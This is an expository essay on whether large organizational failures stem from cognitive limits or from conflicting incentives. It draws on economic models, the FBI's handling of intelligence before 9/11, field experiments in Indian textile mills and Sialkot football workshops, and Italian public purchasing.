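# Are Large Organizational Failures Caused by Cognitive Limits or by Conflicting Incentives?

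## Two explanations of organizational failure and how to tell them apart

An organization, such as a company, ministry, hospital or army, is a group of people who divide up work and coordinate it towards a common purpose. Economists and political scientists use the term "organizational failure" for trouble that comes from an organization's own arrangements, such as who decides, who reports to whom and what earns a promotion. The term excludes failures with outside causes, as when customers abandon a technology that a firm has bet on. Researchers have studied organizational failures since the 1940s, and their explanations fall into two broad groups.

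Garicano and Rayo (2016), in *Why Organizations Fail*, a survey of the economic research, call the two explanations incentive problems and bounded rationality problems. An incentive problem exists when members do not want to act in the organization's interests, and a bounded rationality problem exists when they lack the information to do so. In the draft of that survey, Garicano and Rayo (2015) put the distinction more simply: people fail to act together because they do not want to or because they do not know how to.

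Cognitive limits, also called bounded rationality, restrict what people can know, attend to, compute and communicate, even when they want to serve the organization. Incentives conflict when members gain from acting against the organization's aims, or when groups inside it want different things. The two problems need different remedies. Better information, training or computers help people who do not know what to do, but do little for people who already know and would lose by doing it.

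### Where the two explanations come from

Herbert Simon gave the idea of cognitive limits its modern form. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and in a 1955 paper on rational choice, Simon objected to the economists' picture of a decision-maker who lists every option, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. Real people have neither the time nor the computing power for that. They search until they find an option that meets some standard they have set themselves, and then they stop, which Simon called satisficing. (Friedrich Hayek's point that knowledge of local conditions lies scattered among many people, out of a central planner's reach, is a close relative.)

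In *Organizations* (1958), Simon and James March applied the idea to firms and public bodies. An organization copes with scarce attention by dividing a large problem into small ones and giving each to a department that works by routine. But departments come to treat their own piece as the whole problem. They also pass their conclusions upwards without the evidence behind them, which March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. Whoever reads the summary cannot tell how weak the evidence was. In this account, things can go wrong even if nobody is selfish or dishonest.

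March also helped start the rival account. His 1962 article "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" described the firm as a set of groups with different demands, and the executive as a broker among them. The firm's aim is then whatever bargain the groups have struck, and it may contain contradictions that no one has an interest in resolving. Political conflict in this sense, a struggle between groups over an organization's aims or rewards, can occur even when everyone is fully informed.

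Economists have a separate account of conflict, which starts with a principal, for whom a task is done, and an agent, who does it. For example, a house owner who hires a roofer cannot see under the tiles, so if the roof leaks, the owner does not know whether to blame the roofer or the storm. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that paying by results makes the agent work harder but also exposes him to risks he cannot control, such as bad weather. The best contract therefore balances effort against risk, and any further evidence of how hard the agent worked is worth using. The agency problem is the loss the principal suffers because the agent has different aims and knows things the principal does not.

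In public administration, Graham Allison applied both explanations to the Cuban missile crisis, first in a 1969 article and then in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He set aside the usual assumption that a government acts like one calculating person. In his model of organizational routine, which fits the explanation from cognitive limits, a government does what its departments have learned to do. For example, Soviet crews laid out missile sites in Cuba as they did at home, without camouflage, and American photo analysts recognized the pattern. In his model of government politics, which fits the explanation from conflicting incentives, decisions result from bargaining among officials who want different things because they hold different offices. Allison found evidence for both models in the thirteen-day crisis.

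Terry Moe took the political account further in 1989, arguing that the design of a public agency is a compromise between groups that want it to work and groups that do not. The winners impose detailed rules on the agency so that a future government cannot turn it against them. The losers, whose votes the compromise needs, insist on reviews, appeals and delays. Such an agency may perform badly because some of its designers wanted it to, and more information would not fix that.

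### Rewards and reports

Two further ideas from economics come up in almost every case of failure. One is the multitasking problem, which Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out in 1991. Strong rewards for tasks that are easy to measure draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. Garicano and Rayo give the example of the retailer Sears, which reorganized itself into units, each responsible for its own profit. Former executives recalled that the clothing division cut its sales staff because it knew that staff from other departments would cover the work. This lowered the division's costs, but no unit's accounts showed the cost it imposed on the others.

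The other idea is strategic communication, in which people choose what to report in order to influence the listener's decision. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed it in 1982, for the case in which messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and the listener cannot check them. Garicano and Rayo use a simplified version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boss must decide whether to continue a project or stop it. Success is worth 10 to her and stopping is worth 4. Her subordinate also gets 10 from success, but only 2 if the project stops. Failure is worth nothing to either of them. Only he knows whether the chance of success is 80 percent, 30 percent or zero. At 30 percent, continuing is worth 3 to each of them on average, so she would stop and he would continue. He therefore recommends continuing at both 80 and 30 percent, and recommends stopping only when the project has no chance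 of success, because then he too prefers to stop.

The boss understands all this but cannot correct for it. If five projects in ten have the good odds, three the poor odds and two no chance, a project he advises her to continue has a 61 percent chance of success. She follows his advice, and so continues some projects she would have stopped had she known more. His advice still has some value because they both want to stop hopeless projects. When their interests are close enough, Crawford and Sobel's problem disappears and he can tell her what he knows.

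### One failure, two readings: the FBI before 11 September 2001

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was mainly responsible for preventing terrorist attacks inside the United States, and its failure in 2001 has become a standard case in this literature. *Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) applied organizational economics to the case soon after the official inquiry, and Garicano and Rayo returned to it in their survey.

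Much of the evidence points to incentives. The 9/11 Commission found that the FBI generally measured performance by numbers of arrests, indictments, prosecutions and convictions. Counterterrorism often meant long investigations that produced none of these, and it did little for an agent's career. The bureau's 56 field offices largely set their own priorities. One office took charge of each investigation, and for al Qaeda that was New York. Other offices were reluctant to work on cases that they did not control and that brought them no credit. Richard Posner, a federal judge and Garicano's co-author, argued in a Hoover Institution essay that able recruits prefer work with objective measures of success, so the best of them would drift towards criminal cases whatever training the bureau gave them. He inferred this from what such people would rationally do and offered no figures.

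The same inquiry supports the explanation from cognitive limits nearly as well. The Commission wrote that the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew". Its analysts got information largely through personal relationships with the agents who held it. The 16-week course for new agents spent a total of three days on counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Untranslated intercepts piled up because the bureau had too few Arabic translators. *Law Enforcement, Counterterrorism, and Intelligence Collection in the United States*, an April 2004 statement by the 9/11 Commission's staff, cited an internal review that found 66 percent of the bureau's analysts unqualified for analytical work. The FBI would have had trouble under these conditions even if all its agents had been selfless.

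The two explanations also overlap. In 1999 the FBI created a new division to strengthen its analysis, but according to the Commission's staff, senior managers in the operational divisions resisted it because they feared losing control and resources. So some of the bureau's ignorance resulted from its members' interests. But Garicano and Rayo point out that independent offices and rewards for arrests had worked well for the FBI's old task of solving crimes, which depends on local knowledge. The arrangement became harmful when the task changed.

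Their models show why the outcome alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Two agents can each work on their own case or join forces on a task that succeeds only if both take part. Joint work is worth V to the organization, and each agent receives half of it. The separate cases are worth v₁ and v₂, each between 0 and 1, and each agent keeps the full value of his own. Joint work is better for the organization whenever V is larger than v₁ + v₂. Suppose V is 1.2 and the separate cases are worth 0.7 and 0.1. Together the agents would produce 1.2 instead of 0.8, but the agent with the better case would receive only 0.6 from joint work, so he stays with his own case and gets 0.7. Headquarters could order joint work, but because it does not know v₁ and v₂, it would also order it when separate work is worth more. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, always ordering joint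 work is better on average than letting the agents choose only when V exceeds √5 − 1, or about 1.24.

Garicano and Rayo then run the same game with agents who want only what is best for the organization, but who can describe the value of their own cases to each other only as "high" or "low". When V equals 1, a well-chosen cutoff between the two words recovers nearly 90 percent of the value that a rigid rule would waste. But if one agent takes "high" to mean "low" and the other does not know it, they never succeed at the joint task. Someone who saw only that two offices had failed to work together could not tell whether conflicting incentives or limited communication was the cause.

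### Five situations

To tell the explanations apart, one has to ask who knew what, and who gained. The answers sort most failures into five situations.

- Nobody knew. Before September 2001 the FBI had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the United States, as the 9/11 Commission found. The pieces existed, but no one had put them together.
- Someone knew but could not get it across. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq. The helicopter crews knew perfectly well who they were. But the Army and the Air Force used the same abbreviations for different zones and did not share the electronic codes that mark an aircraft as friendly, so the helicopters answered the jets' query with the wrong code.
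- People sincerely believed something false. After a bomb attack on the World Trade Center in 1993, the FBI quickly caught most of the plotters and prosecutors won convictions. In the Commission's account, this success left the impression that the legal system could cope with terrorism, and for years neither the president's advisers nor Congress nor the press questioned it.
- Someone knew and gained from silence. Bruno Iksil, a trader at the bank JPMorgan whom the press called the "London whale", lost heavily on very large bets in 2012. He and his direct boss hid the losses for months by recording the trades at the most favourable prices of the day, which gave them time to try to win the money back.
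- Groups disagreed about the aim. The NASDAQ stock exchange traded electronically from its beginning. The New York Stock Exchange had got only as far as a hybrid system by 2005, because the specialists who traded on its floor stood to lose their living and had the power to block the change. Everyone involved understood the technology.

The first three of these appear to involve cognitive limits and the last two conflict, but incentives can also cause what looks like a cognitive limit. Garicano and Rayo describe a boss who takes care not to know. Her subordinate shares her interests and can prove what he reports, so there is no strategic communication between them. But shareholders or courts will punish her if she asks for information, hears bad news, goes ahead and fails. If she never asks, she can plead ignorance. With the odds from the earlier example, going ahead without asking is worth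 4.9 to her on average. If stopping is worth 4, then asking and going ahead only on good news is worth 6, so she asks. If stopping is worth only 1, asking is worth 4.5 and she would rather not know. An investigator would find that nobody at the top had been informed, and might well recommend a better reporting system. Garicano and Rayo see something like this at the oil company BP, where, according to a panel on refinery safety, cost pressures had kept staff from asking the right questions until they stopped asking.

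Conflicting incentives can also put unskilled people in charge. Among the Spanish savings banks that failed after 2008, those whose chairman had neither graduate education nor banking experience had around 40 percent more bad loans than those whose chairman had both. Garicano and Rayo classify this as a case of cognitive limits, since the wrong people held the posts where skill mattered most. Barron and Powell note in *Why Organizations Fail*, a review of Garicano and Rayo's survey, that those people were political appointees. A full account of the savings banks therefore needs cognitive limits to explain the bad loans and conflicting incentives to explain the appointments.

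### Three tests

Insiders' decisions about their own money are harder to fake than their later accounts of what they believed. Managers who privately took the same risk that they took for their employer probably thought it was safe, but those who sold out while reassuring everyone else probably did not. This test distinguishes honest mistakes from keeping quiet for profit. Economists have applied it to the homes that American bankers bought for themselves before the 2008 crisis.

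The test needs a private investment that carries the same risk as the organization's, so it can't be used for most of government. An FBI agent, for example, had no way to bet on whether al Qaeda would succeed. Sales are also ambiguous, because an executive may sell shares for an unrelated reason, such as paying for a divorce. More seriously, the test can show what people believed but not why they believed it. Someone whose bonus depends on a rosy view may sincerely come to hold that view and invest accordingly, in which case the incentive is still the cause even though the belief is honest.

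A stronger method is to change either incentives or knowledge, hold the other fixed, and see whether behaviour changes. Garicano and Rayo describe two such studies of incentives. In the first, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues found that managers on fixed wages favoured workers with whom they had social ties, while managers on performance bonuses favoured the ablest. The managers could therefore tell who was able, but had little reason to act on it before the bonuses. In the second, bank loan officers rated their clients too favourably while the relationship continued, and more accurately when they were about to hand the client over to a colleague. On the knowledge side, doctors had nothing to gain from bloodstream infections in intensive care, but a five-point checklist for inserting catheters was associated with an 82 percent fall in them.

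However, changes that affect only one factor are rare. In the hospitals with the checklist, staff also stopped colleagues who skipped a step, so the change affected authority as well as memory. A change that has no effect can also mislead, because people may lack both the knowledge and the motive. Supplying only one then achieves nothing, and each experiment on its own will seem to rule out a factor that matters.

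The FBI's attempts at reform show how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart outside an experiment. In 1998 the bureau declared national and economic security, including counterterrorism, its top priority. But its leaders left the measures of success much as they were, and in 2000 the bureau still had twice as many agents on drug enforcement as on counterterrorism. That fits conflicting incentives. But when Dale Watson, the first head of the bureau's Counterterrorism Division, presented a strategy to the field offices that same year, their chiefs replied that they did not have the analysts, linguists or technical experts to carry it out. Many of them could not have done what Watson asked even if they had wanted to.

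The last test is to trace where a warning stopped. On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo suggesting that Usama Bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, traces the memo's path through the bureau. The Phoenix office took until 27 July to enter it in the FBI's computer system. On 30 July an assistant at headquarters assigned it to a specialist outside the Bin Laden unit. She thought it belonged with that unit and discussed it with a colleague there, who agreed to take it on but wanted to do some research first. On 7 August the specialist marked the item as closed, with a note that they would come back to it, because her chief had told staff to close items promptly. The colleague was dealing with several threats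 of imminent attack and had not returned to the memo by 11 September. No supervisor at headquarters had read it. An agent on New York's Bin Laden squad had read it and thought the theory was faulty.

This looks like a case of cognitive limits, with too few people, too much paper and a computer system that did not alert the recipients Williams had named on the memo. The Inspector General blamed the system more than the individuals. But the same investigators also heard that a supervisor in New York had blocked a report analysts had proposed on signs that al Qaeda was planning an attack, out of concern that defence lawyers might obtain it in a prosecution. The supervisor was protecting a conviction, which was what the FBI rewarded.

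Tracing also has limits, because investigators choose which document to trace in hindsight. Williams had marked his memo "routine" and offered a theory, without knowledge of any particular plot, and the Inspector General could not say that better handling would have uncovered the attacks. Tracing can also lead to an understaffed desk without explaining why it was understaffed. The only strategic analyst on Bin Laden matters had moved to another unit in July, and the bureau had not replaced her, which may have been an oversight or may have reflected how little its managers valued analysis. Tracing also misses any warning that someone decided not to write.

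### The ten largest bankruptcies

Counting how many failures each explanation fits might settle the question. Garicano and Rayo began such a count, at a referee's suggestion, with the ten largest bankruptcies in the United States between 1980 and 2014.

| Companies | Garicano and Rayo's reading |
|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers, Washington Mutual, CIT Group, MF Global | Short-term rewards at the expense of long-term survival |
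| WorldCom, Conseco | Empire building: managers wanted to run a larger company |
| General Motors, Chrysler | A mixture: an outdated structure, biased reporting, resistance to change, incompatible vocabularies |
| Energy Future Holdings | Wrong bets, with heavy debt, on rising gas prices |
| Enron | Crime, which the survey leaves out |

The failures of the four financial firms are a version of the multitasking problem that plays out over time. A trader with an annual bonus profits from a position that earns a little in most years and ruins the bank in a rare bad one. On this reading, incentives fully explain six of the ten cases and partly explain the two car makers' failures. Garicano and Rayo group Energy Future Holdings with the banks, although its wrong forecast of gas prices could as easily have been an honest mistake. Enron's managers deceived investors for gain, which is also a conflict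 of incentives. Only the car makers' incompatible vocabularies clearly result from cognitive limits.

The tally is lopsided, but there are good reasons not to rely on it. The two economists chose the main cases in their survey for their notoriety, and they offer them as "parables", not as direct evidence of causes. They also warn that people can see a pattern in hindsight where there was only chance. The ten bankruptcies are a less arbitrary sample, but the economists say it over-represents financial firms, because of the 2008 crisis, and empire builders, because the firms were selected by size. It contains no public agencies.

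More importantly, the survey does not cover failures that come from individual biases, such as overconfidence, or the psychology of groups. Someone who looks for incentive problems using models that are mostly about incentives will tend to find them. The survey also offers no explanation of why an organization adopted bad arrangements in the first place. Lehman's bonuses may have rewarded reckless trades, but if the board approved those bonuses without understanding their consequences, the failure began with a cognitive limit. Blaming short-term rewards for the banks' failures also assumes that the people who took the risks recognized those risks. If they believed the investments were safe, a different bonus scheme might have changed little.

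### What each explanation predicts about AI

The two explanations lead to very different estimates of what an AI adviser could do for an institution. An AI adviser is an AI system that informs or recommends decisions that people still make.

If cognitive limits cause most failures, a capable adviser would be very valuable. It could read every memo sent to an overloaded manager, combine information held in 56 different offices, and translate between departments that use the same word for different things. A model by Garicano and Rayo, built for human managers, gives some idea of how much such an adviser could help. Workers solve simple problems themselves and take difficult ones to a manager, whose time is limited. Suppose that half of all problems are difficult, that a difficult problem is worth five times as much as a simple one, and that helping one worker takes a tenth of the manager's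 time. The manager can then serve 20 workers. If the manager is skilled, the group produces 60 units. If she changes places with one of the unskilled workers, it produces 12.5, because she now applies her skill only to her own problems. An adviser that everybody could consult at once would bring skill to every difficult problem and remove the limit on the manager's time.

If conflict causes most failures, the same adviser may achieve little. The boss who gained by not asking her subordinate will not ask a machine either, especially if it keeps a record of her questions. The subordinate who wants his project to continue can have the adviser write the best possible case for it. In a dispute about aims, each side will use the adviser to find arguments, and whichever side controls it will have an advantage.

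Sometimes an organization may fail even though its members already know everything relevant. In Garicano and Rayo's model of vested interests, two colleagues produce 100 and share it equally. A new technology would raise the total to 150, but it would also shift power, so that one of them would receive 112.5 and the other 37.5. The one who stands to lose can refuse to cooperate. The firm would then rely on its reputation and produce, say, 80, of which he would get 40. Because he prefers 40 to 37.5, and his colleague knows this, she never introduces the technology. The gain of 50 would be more than enough to compensate him, but the firm cannot commit to paying him. Both of them know every number in this example, so an adviser that proved to them that the new technology was better would not change the outcome.

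## Why Indian textile mills and Pakistani football makers left profitable methods unused

In the model of vested interests, two colleagues leave a better technology unused although both know what it is worth. Real firms also leave profitable methods unused, but their owners may not know how much they would gain from them. Two teams of economists ran field experiments on this in South Asia and reached opposite conclusions. The team in textile mills near Mumbai blamed a lack of information, while the team working with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, blamed a conflict between owners and workers.

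### The mills near Mumbai

In 2008 Nicholas Bloom and four other economists began an experiment with 17 Indian textile firms that ran 28 plants. *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that the average firm had about 270 employees and sales of US$7.5 million a year, which put it among the largest 1 percent of Indian manufacturers. Yet oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours spoiled so much cloth that checking and mending took up 19 percent of the factories' manpower. The plants often had no formal system for storing yarn and spare parts.

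Consultants from an international firm spent a month examining every plant. They set up records of output, quality, inventory and energy use, analyzed each plant's management and recommended changes. The researchers had chosen 11 of the firms at random, and there the consultants stayed another four months, spending about 15 days a month on each plant. They helped managers introduce 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as keeping the floor clear, recording defects by type and reviewing the records daily, and rewarding workers and managers for performance.

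In the plants that received this help, defects fell by about half and output rose by 9.4 percent. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues found in *Does Management Matter* that productivity, meaning output relative to the labour, machinery and materials used, rose by 17 percent in the first year. They estimated the extra profit at about US$325,000 a year per plant. Within three years, the firms that received help had opened more new plants than the others.

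Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had not adopted the methods earlier mainly because they lacked information, even though the methods were no secret and the gain was large. Owners knew about common practices, such as measuring defects, machine stoppages and stocks, but apparently doubted that these would raise profits. Many had never heard of less common ones, such as daily factory meetings and standard operating procedures. Competition had not driven the badly run firms out of business, apparently because limits on managers' time kept better-run firms from growing at their expense.

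J-PAL reasonably calls the evidence for this explanation speculative. The economists assigned the help at random, so the 17 percent is a fair measure of what it achieved, although the sample of 17 firms is small. But they did not vary the owners' knowledge separately from other factors. The 38 practices included performance pay, which changes incentives, and the consultants were on site to help carry out the practices.

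The six comparison firms also received the diagnosis and the recommendations, so the experiment measured the effect of four months of help beyond the recommendations. If the owners had lacked only a list of good practices, the first month would have supplied it, and the two groups should have ended up closer together. Perhaps owners had to see the practices work in their own plants before they believed in them, or perhaps they believed the consultants from the start but could not get their managers to act.

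Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants eight years after the consultants had left and reported their findings in *Do Management Interventions Last* (2020). The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used significantly more of them than the comparison plants did. The gap in performance also lasted. Innovation Growth Lab, which collects the results of such trials, puts the increase in looms per employee at 26.7 percent, which came from cutting the workforce by a quarter.

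Two of the most common reasons firms gave for dropping practices were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Cognitive limits could explain both, since a routine that only one manager understands is likely to end when that manager leaves, and an overloaded director may stop checking the daily figures.

Many of the practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had reached other firms. This is perhaps the best evidence that information mattered, because the owners had seen the practices work in one of their own plants and their competitors had not. It isn't conclusive, because an owner who had learned in one plant how to overcome his managers' resistance could do the same in the next.

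### A better way to cut pentagons

Sialkot makes about 30 million footballs a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a worker cuts from sheets of artificial leather called rexine, using a metal die and a hydraulic press. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so only about 8 percent of the sheet goes to waste, mostly around the edges. Pentagons leave gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 percent.

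*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes how the research team found a less wasteful way to cut pentagons. They first paid a consultant US$4,125 to find an improvement, without success. Then Eric Verhoogen, a member of the team, happened to watch an online video of a Chinese factory that cut pentagons in an unfamiliar pattern. He and an architect, Annalisa Guzzini, drew up a die in which neighbouring pentagons share half an edge instead of a whole one. The team discovered only later that mathematicians knew the pattern well and that Wikipedia's article on the pentagon showed it. So until 2012, ignorance was enough to explain the waste in most of Sialkot's workshops, since the solution was publicly available but hardly anyone had thought to look for it.

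A cutter gets about 250 pentagons from a sheet with the old die and at least 272 of the most common size with the new one. This lowers the cost of material per pentagon by 6.76 percent at the median firm. Pentagons account for about a third of the material in a ball, and the material, including its cloth backing and glue, makes up about 45 percent of the ball's cost. The saving is therefore 6.76 percent × 0.33 × 0.45, or about 1 percent of total cost. After allowing for slower cutting, the median firm would gain about US$413 a month, and because profit margins in Sialkot are only about 8 percent, the die would add roughly a tenth to its profits. A firm that had to buy everything needed for the change would recover the cost in 43 days.

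In May 2012 Atkin and colleagues gave the die to 35 firms chosen by lot. Another 18 firms received US$300 in cash, the price of the die, and 79 received nothing. In each of the 35 workshops, the team taught a cutter to use the die while the owner watched, and continued until the cutter got 272 pentagons from one sheet. No cutter needed more than three sheets. The team expected these firms to adopt the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the rest of the city. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

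This first experiment taught firms about the die without changing pay, so ignorance of the die could no longer explain the waste. One of the largest firms in Sialkot, which had received nothing from the researchers, bought 40 of the dies and came to use them for all of its production, which suggests that the die was not less profitable than the researchers thought. They found no robust link between adoption and a firm's size, the quality of its balls, or the skill of its managers or workers, but with so few adopters, this is weak evidence either way.

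In the spring of 2013 Atkin and colleagues asked the firms that had not adopted the die why they hadn't. Of the 18 that answered, ten said the main obstacle was their cutters' unwillingness to work with it. Four named problems with printing logos on the panels. A new printing screen costs only about US$6, so the team suspects that the printers were resisting too.

### What a cutter loses and an owner gains

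More than nine in ten firms paid their cutters a piece rate, typically 1.5 rupees (about 1.5 US cents) a ball, however much rexine they wasted. The new die needs more careful placing, which slows the cutter down. When the team later timed cutters, a sheet took 2 minutes 52 seconds on average with the new die, compared with about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. Nobody could be sure of the difference beforehand, and the researchers cautiously assumed in their own calculations that pentagons would take twice as long.

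A cutter who earns US$150 a month and spends a third of his time on pentagons would earn only about US$112 for the same hours if pentagons took him twice as long, because three hours' work would take four. At the speed the team measured, he would lose at most about US$13 a month, but he does not know this before he tries. Under a fixed piece rate, he bears the loss and the owner keeps all of the saving on rexine. The owner of a median firm could pay the cutter for the doubled time and still save about US$149 a month per cutter.

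The cutter is also the person the owner asks about dies. In one workshop, the owner told the team that the new die yielded only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. The cutter privately estimated 10 to 12, and had just cut 279 pentagons from a sheet while the team timed him. When the owner asked him, the cutter answered "only 2 to 4 extra panels". The owner then had him cut a sheet, counted 275 pentagons, and later adopted the die.

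An owner may have good reason to take a cutter's advice about a die even when the cutter has an obvious interest in the answer. Atkin and colleagues treat this as a case of strategic communication. Both want a faster die, and they disagree only about one that is slower but saves material. An owner who thinks such a die is unlikely is better off following the cutter's advice, even though he will occasionally miss a good one.

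An earlier invention fits this account. In 1994 firms in Sialkot began to use a die that cut two pentagons at a time instead of one, which made cutters faster but saved no material. All 14 owners who could remember said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 said their cutters had not resisted. The owners were recalling events from 20 years earlier, but in the same trade and under the same piece rates. The large firm that bought 40 of the new dies also fits the account, because it paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus. It had done so for years, partly because a foreign client wanted every worker to earn the legal minimum wage.

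### The bonus experiment

Atkin and colleagues wanted to test their explanation directly by raising the piece rate for work with the new die. The firms were too reluctant to share the production figures this required, so the team offered a one-time payment instead. In September 2013, 31 of the 35 firms were still making footballs. The team randomly assigned 15 of them to a bonus group and 16 to a reminder group.

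The team reminded owners in both groups of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. In the bonus group, it also explained to each owner why his workers might resist the die, and offered one cutter US$150 and one printer US$120, about a month's earnings for each. The workers received a third of the money at once. To earn the rest, the cutter had to cut 272 pentagons from a sheet in three minutes in front of the owner, after about a month to practise. The team supplied 20 sheets of rexine for practice and paid the owner US$50 for his overheads.

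Two firms in the bonus group and three in the reminder group had already adopted the die, which left 13 in each. Of the 13 in the bonus group, eight accepted the offer and five adopted the die within six months. None of the 13 in the reminder group adopted it in that time, but one did in the following six months.

The firms that refused the bonus may have had the least to gain from the die, so the researchers' main estimate compares all firms that were offered the bonus with all those that were not. The offer raised the chance of adoption by 32 percentage points. After a year the figure was 27 points.

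Five firms is a small number to base a conclusion on. If five of the 26 firms were going to adopt the die anyway, the probability that a random draw would put all five in the bonus group is about 2 percent. Atkin and colleagues ran a more exact version of this check, which followed the way they had drawn lots among groups of similar firms. None of the nearly 26 million possible draws would have produced a larger effect than the one they saw after six months. The result after a year is less secure, since about 6 percent of the draws would have produced a larger effect, or 12 percent under a stricter definition of adoption. If the die is good, the effect should fade somewhat as the other firms find out. The experiment is much better evidence that the bonus had an effect than of how large the effect was.

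One rival explanation is that the team simply subsidized the cost of switching, with payments of US$320 per firm, including US$50 to the owner. If owners were sure that the die worked and faced no hidden costs, keeping the old die made sense for nine in ten non-adopters only at an interest rate above about 14 percent a month, but owners reported paying between 9 and 25 percent a year.

Hidden costs, such as the trouble of changing a routine, could explain why so few firms adopted the die at first. But in most cases, costs that high would be too large for US$320 to make a difference. In the researchers' simulations, a subsidy of that size raised adoption by only 1 percentage point if owners thought the die had an even chance of working. The increase reached 24 points only if owners thought the chance was 1 percent, which is implausible for people who had seen the die work.

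The offer probably didn't work just by drawing the owners' attention to the die, because the reminder group received the same reminder and did nothing for six months. Atkin and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the money convinced owners that the researchers were confident in the die. They think this is unlikely, because they had visited every firm many times and spent far more than US$320 on surveying each one. They believe the owners doubted the team's knowledge of the football trade, not its confidence. Small firms might have the same doubt about an AI adviser.

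The researchers do not address the fact that the bonus group received an explanation of the workers' motives as well as money, while the reminder group received neither. An owner who learns why his cutter dislikes the die may discount the cutter's opinion and ask for a demonstration, even without a bonus. A third group that received only the explanation would have shown whether it had this effect, but 31 firms were hardly enough for two groups.

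Some comments the team heard suggest that the money mattered. One cutter turned down the 15,000-rupee bonus because the owner would not pay him for the extra panels, and said it was not worth "all the tensions in future". The bonus would cover about a year of losses for a cutter who lost US$13 a month.

### How each problem keeps the other going

Football makers in Sialkot at first lacked knowledge about the die, and supplying that knowledge achieved little. Changing incentives then had an effect, largely because it led cutters to show owners what the die could do. Someone who had interviewed only the owner with the "2 to 4" panels would have reported that he doubted the die's value. Bloom and colleagues heard similar doubts from Indian mill owners about whether measuring defects would be profitable. Atkin and colleagues suggest that conflicts of interest inside firms may be one source of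 the ignorance that the Indian study found.

It is uncertain whether mill managers misled owners about the 38 practices, and none of the published results mentioned here shows that they did. But some managers had a motive to do so. In an article from Stanford University's business school (Stanford GSB, 2010), Bloom described how a plant manager might buy yarn from a friend at 110 percent of the market price and take a kickback. Such a manager would not want daily records of yarn purchases.

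The risk of theft also took up owners' time. To prevent kickbacks, owners typically made all the major decisions themselves, and families did not appoint outsiders as senior managers. John Roberts, another of the economists, told Stanford GSB that the family that owned the best-managed firm in the study had only one adult man, who had to be at the plant every day. Once he had better data from the plant, he could stay away more and opened two others. The directors' shortage of time, which the follow-up study names as a reason for dropping practices, was therefore partly the result of an agency problem. Better information also eased that problem here, since an owner who sees daily figures for stocks and prices can notice a theft.

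The two teams also supplied very different amounts of knowledge. The consultants in India spent about 75 days in each plant over five months, long enough to see for themselves what a manager might prefer to hide. The football makers got a 30-minute demonstration, after which the owners had to rely on what their cutters told them. If an adviser had stayed in each Sialkot workshop for months and counted the pentagons, more owners might have adopted the die without any bonus. The failure of the first experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against brief instruction than against supplying knowledge in general.

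It is still unclear why the owners in Sialkot did not change the pay themselves. Most piece rates there are round figures, and the next one above 1.5 rupees is 2, an increase of a third. Cutters' wages are less than half a percent of the median firm's costs, so this increase would add about 0.15 percent to total costs, while the slower die would save about 1 percent. One owner told the team that he already paid his cutter an extra 100 rupees a day to compensate for using the slower die, and that this was not a big deal.

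Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners may never have thought of tying pay to the die, in which case their ignorance allowed the conflict to continue. Alternatively, owners may have thought of it and expected the trouble to outweigh the benefit. The researchers prefer the second explanation because useful inventions of this kind are rare in Sialkot, so an owner has little reason to upset a settled pay system for them. When they asked 18 owners, the most common reply, from six of them, was that workers would come to expect further incentives. The next most common were that workers would think it unfair and that the idea had not occurred to the owner. Cutters mostly said that it was not their place to suggest it. Pay was slow to change anyway. Ten of 24 firms left the head cutter's rate unchanged for 13 months while prices rose by 8.4 percent a year.

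The researchers concede that their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the owner behaves the same way in both. The team explained the conflict to the owners in the bonus group, yet only one firm in either group later reported changing its wages because of the die, which is weak evidence against simple oversight. But few owners answered the question about wages, and in the firms that adopted the die, the bonus had already persuaded the cutter. A better test would be to show owners how to tie pay to the new die, offer their workers nothing, and count how many owners changed the pay rate.

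## How much of the waste in public purchasing benefits the buyer

The cutters in Sialkot had a reason to keep the old die because they expected to lose money by saving rexine for their employers. Government officials who buy paper, chairs and laptops also spend somebody else's money, and they often pay more than necessary. Some gain from this, for example when a supplier hands back part of the price as a bribe. Others overpay because they don't know the market, or because the rules make buying slow and expensive.

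In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) named two kinds of overspending. Active waste benefits the official who makes the decision, for example through a bribe, while passive waste, such as costs added by red tape, benefits no decision-maker. They estimated both kinds in purchases by Italian public bodies and concluded that 83 percent of the waste was passive.

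### What Italian public bodies paid

The data come from a survey that the Italian statistical office and the Treasury sent to public bodies accounting for about 80 percent of the public sector's spending on goods and services. More than 70 percent replied. A later reanalysis, *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023), describes 6,068 purchases of 21 kinds of goods by 208 bodies between 1999 and 2005. The buyers ranged from ministries to mountain village councils. For each purchase, the survey recorded the price, the quantity, the date and details such as a laptop's processor and screen size, so the economists could compare the prices of similar items.

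Within a single year, laptop prices averaged about 1,200 euros, with a standard deviation of 36 percent of that average. Differences in quality explain some of this variation, but the figure for ordinary paper, which varies little in quality, was 38 percent.

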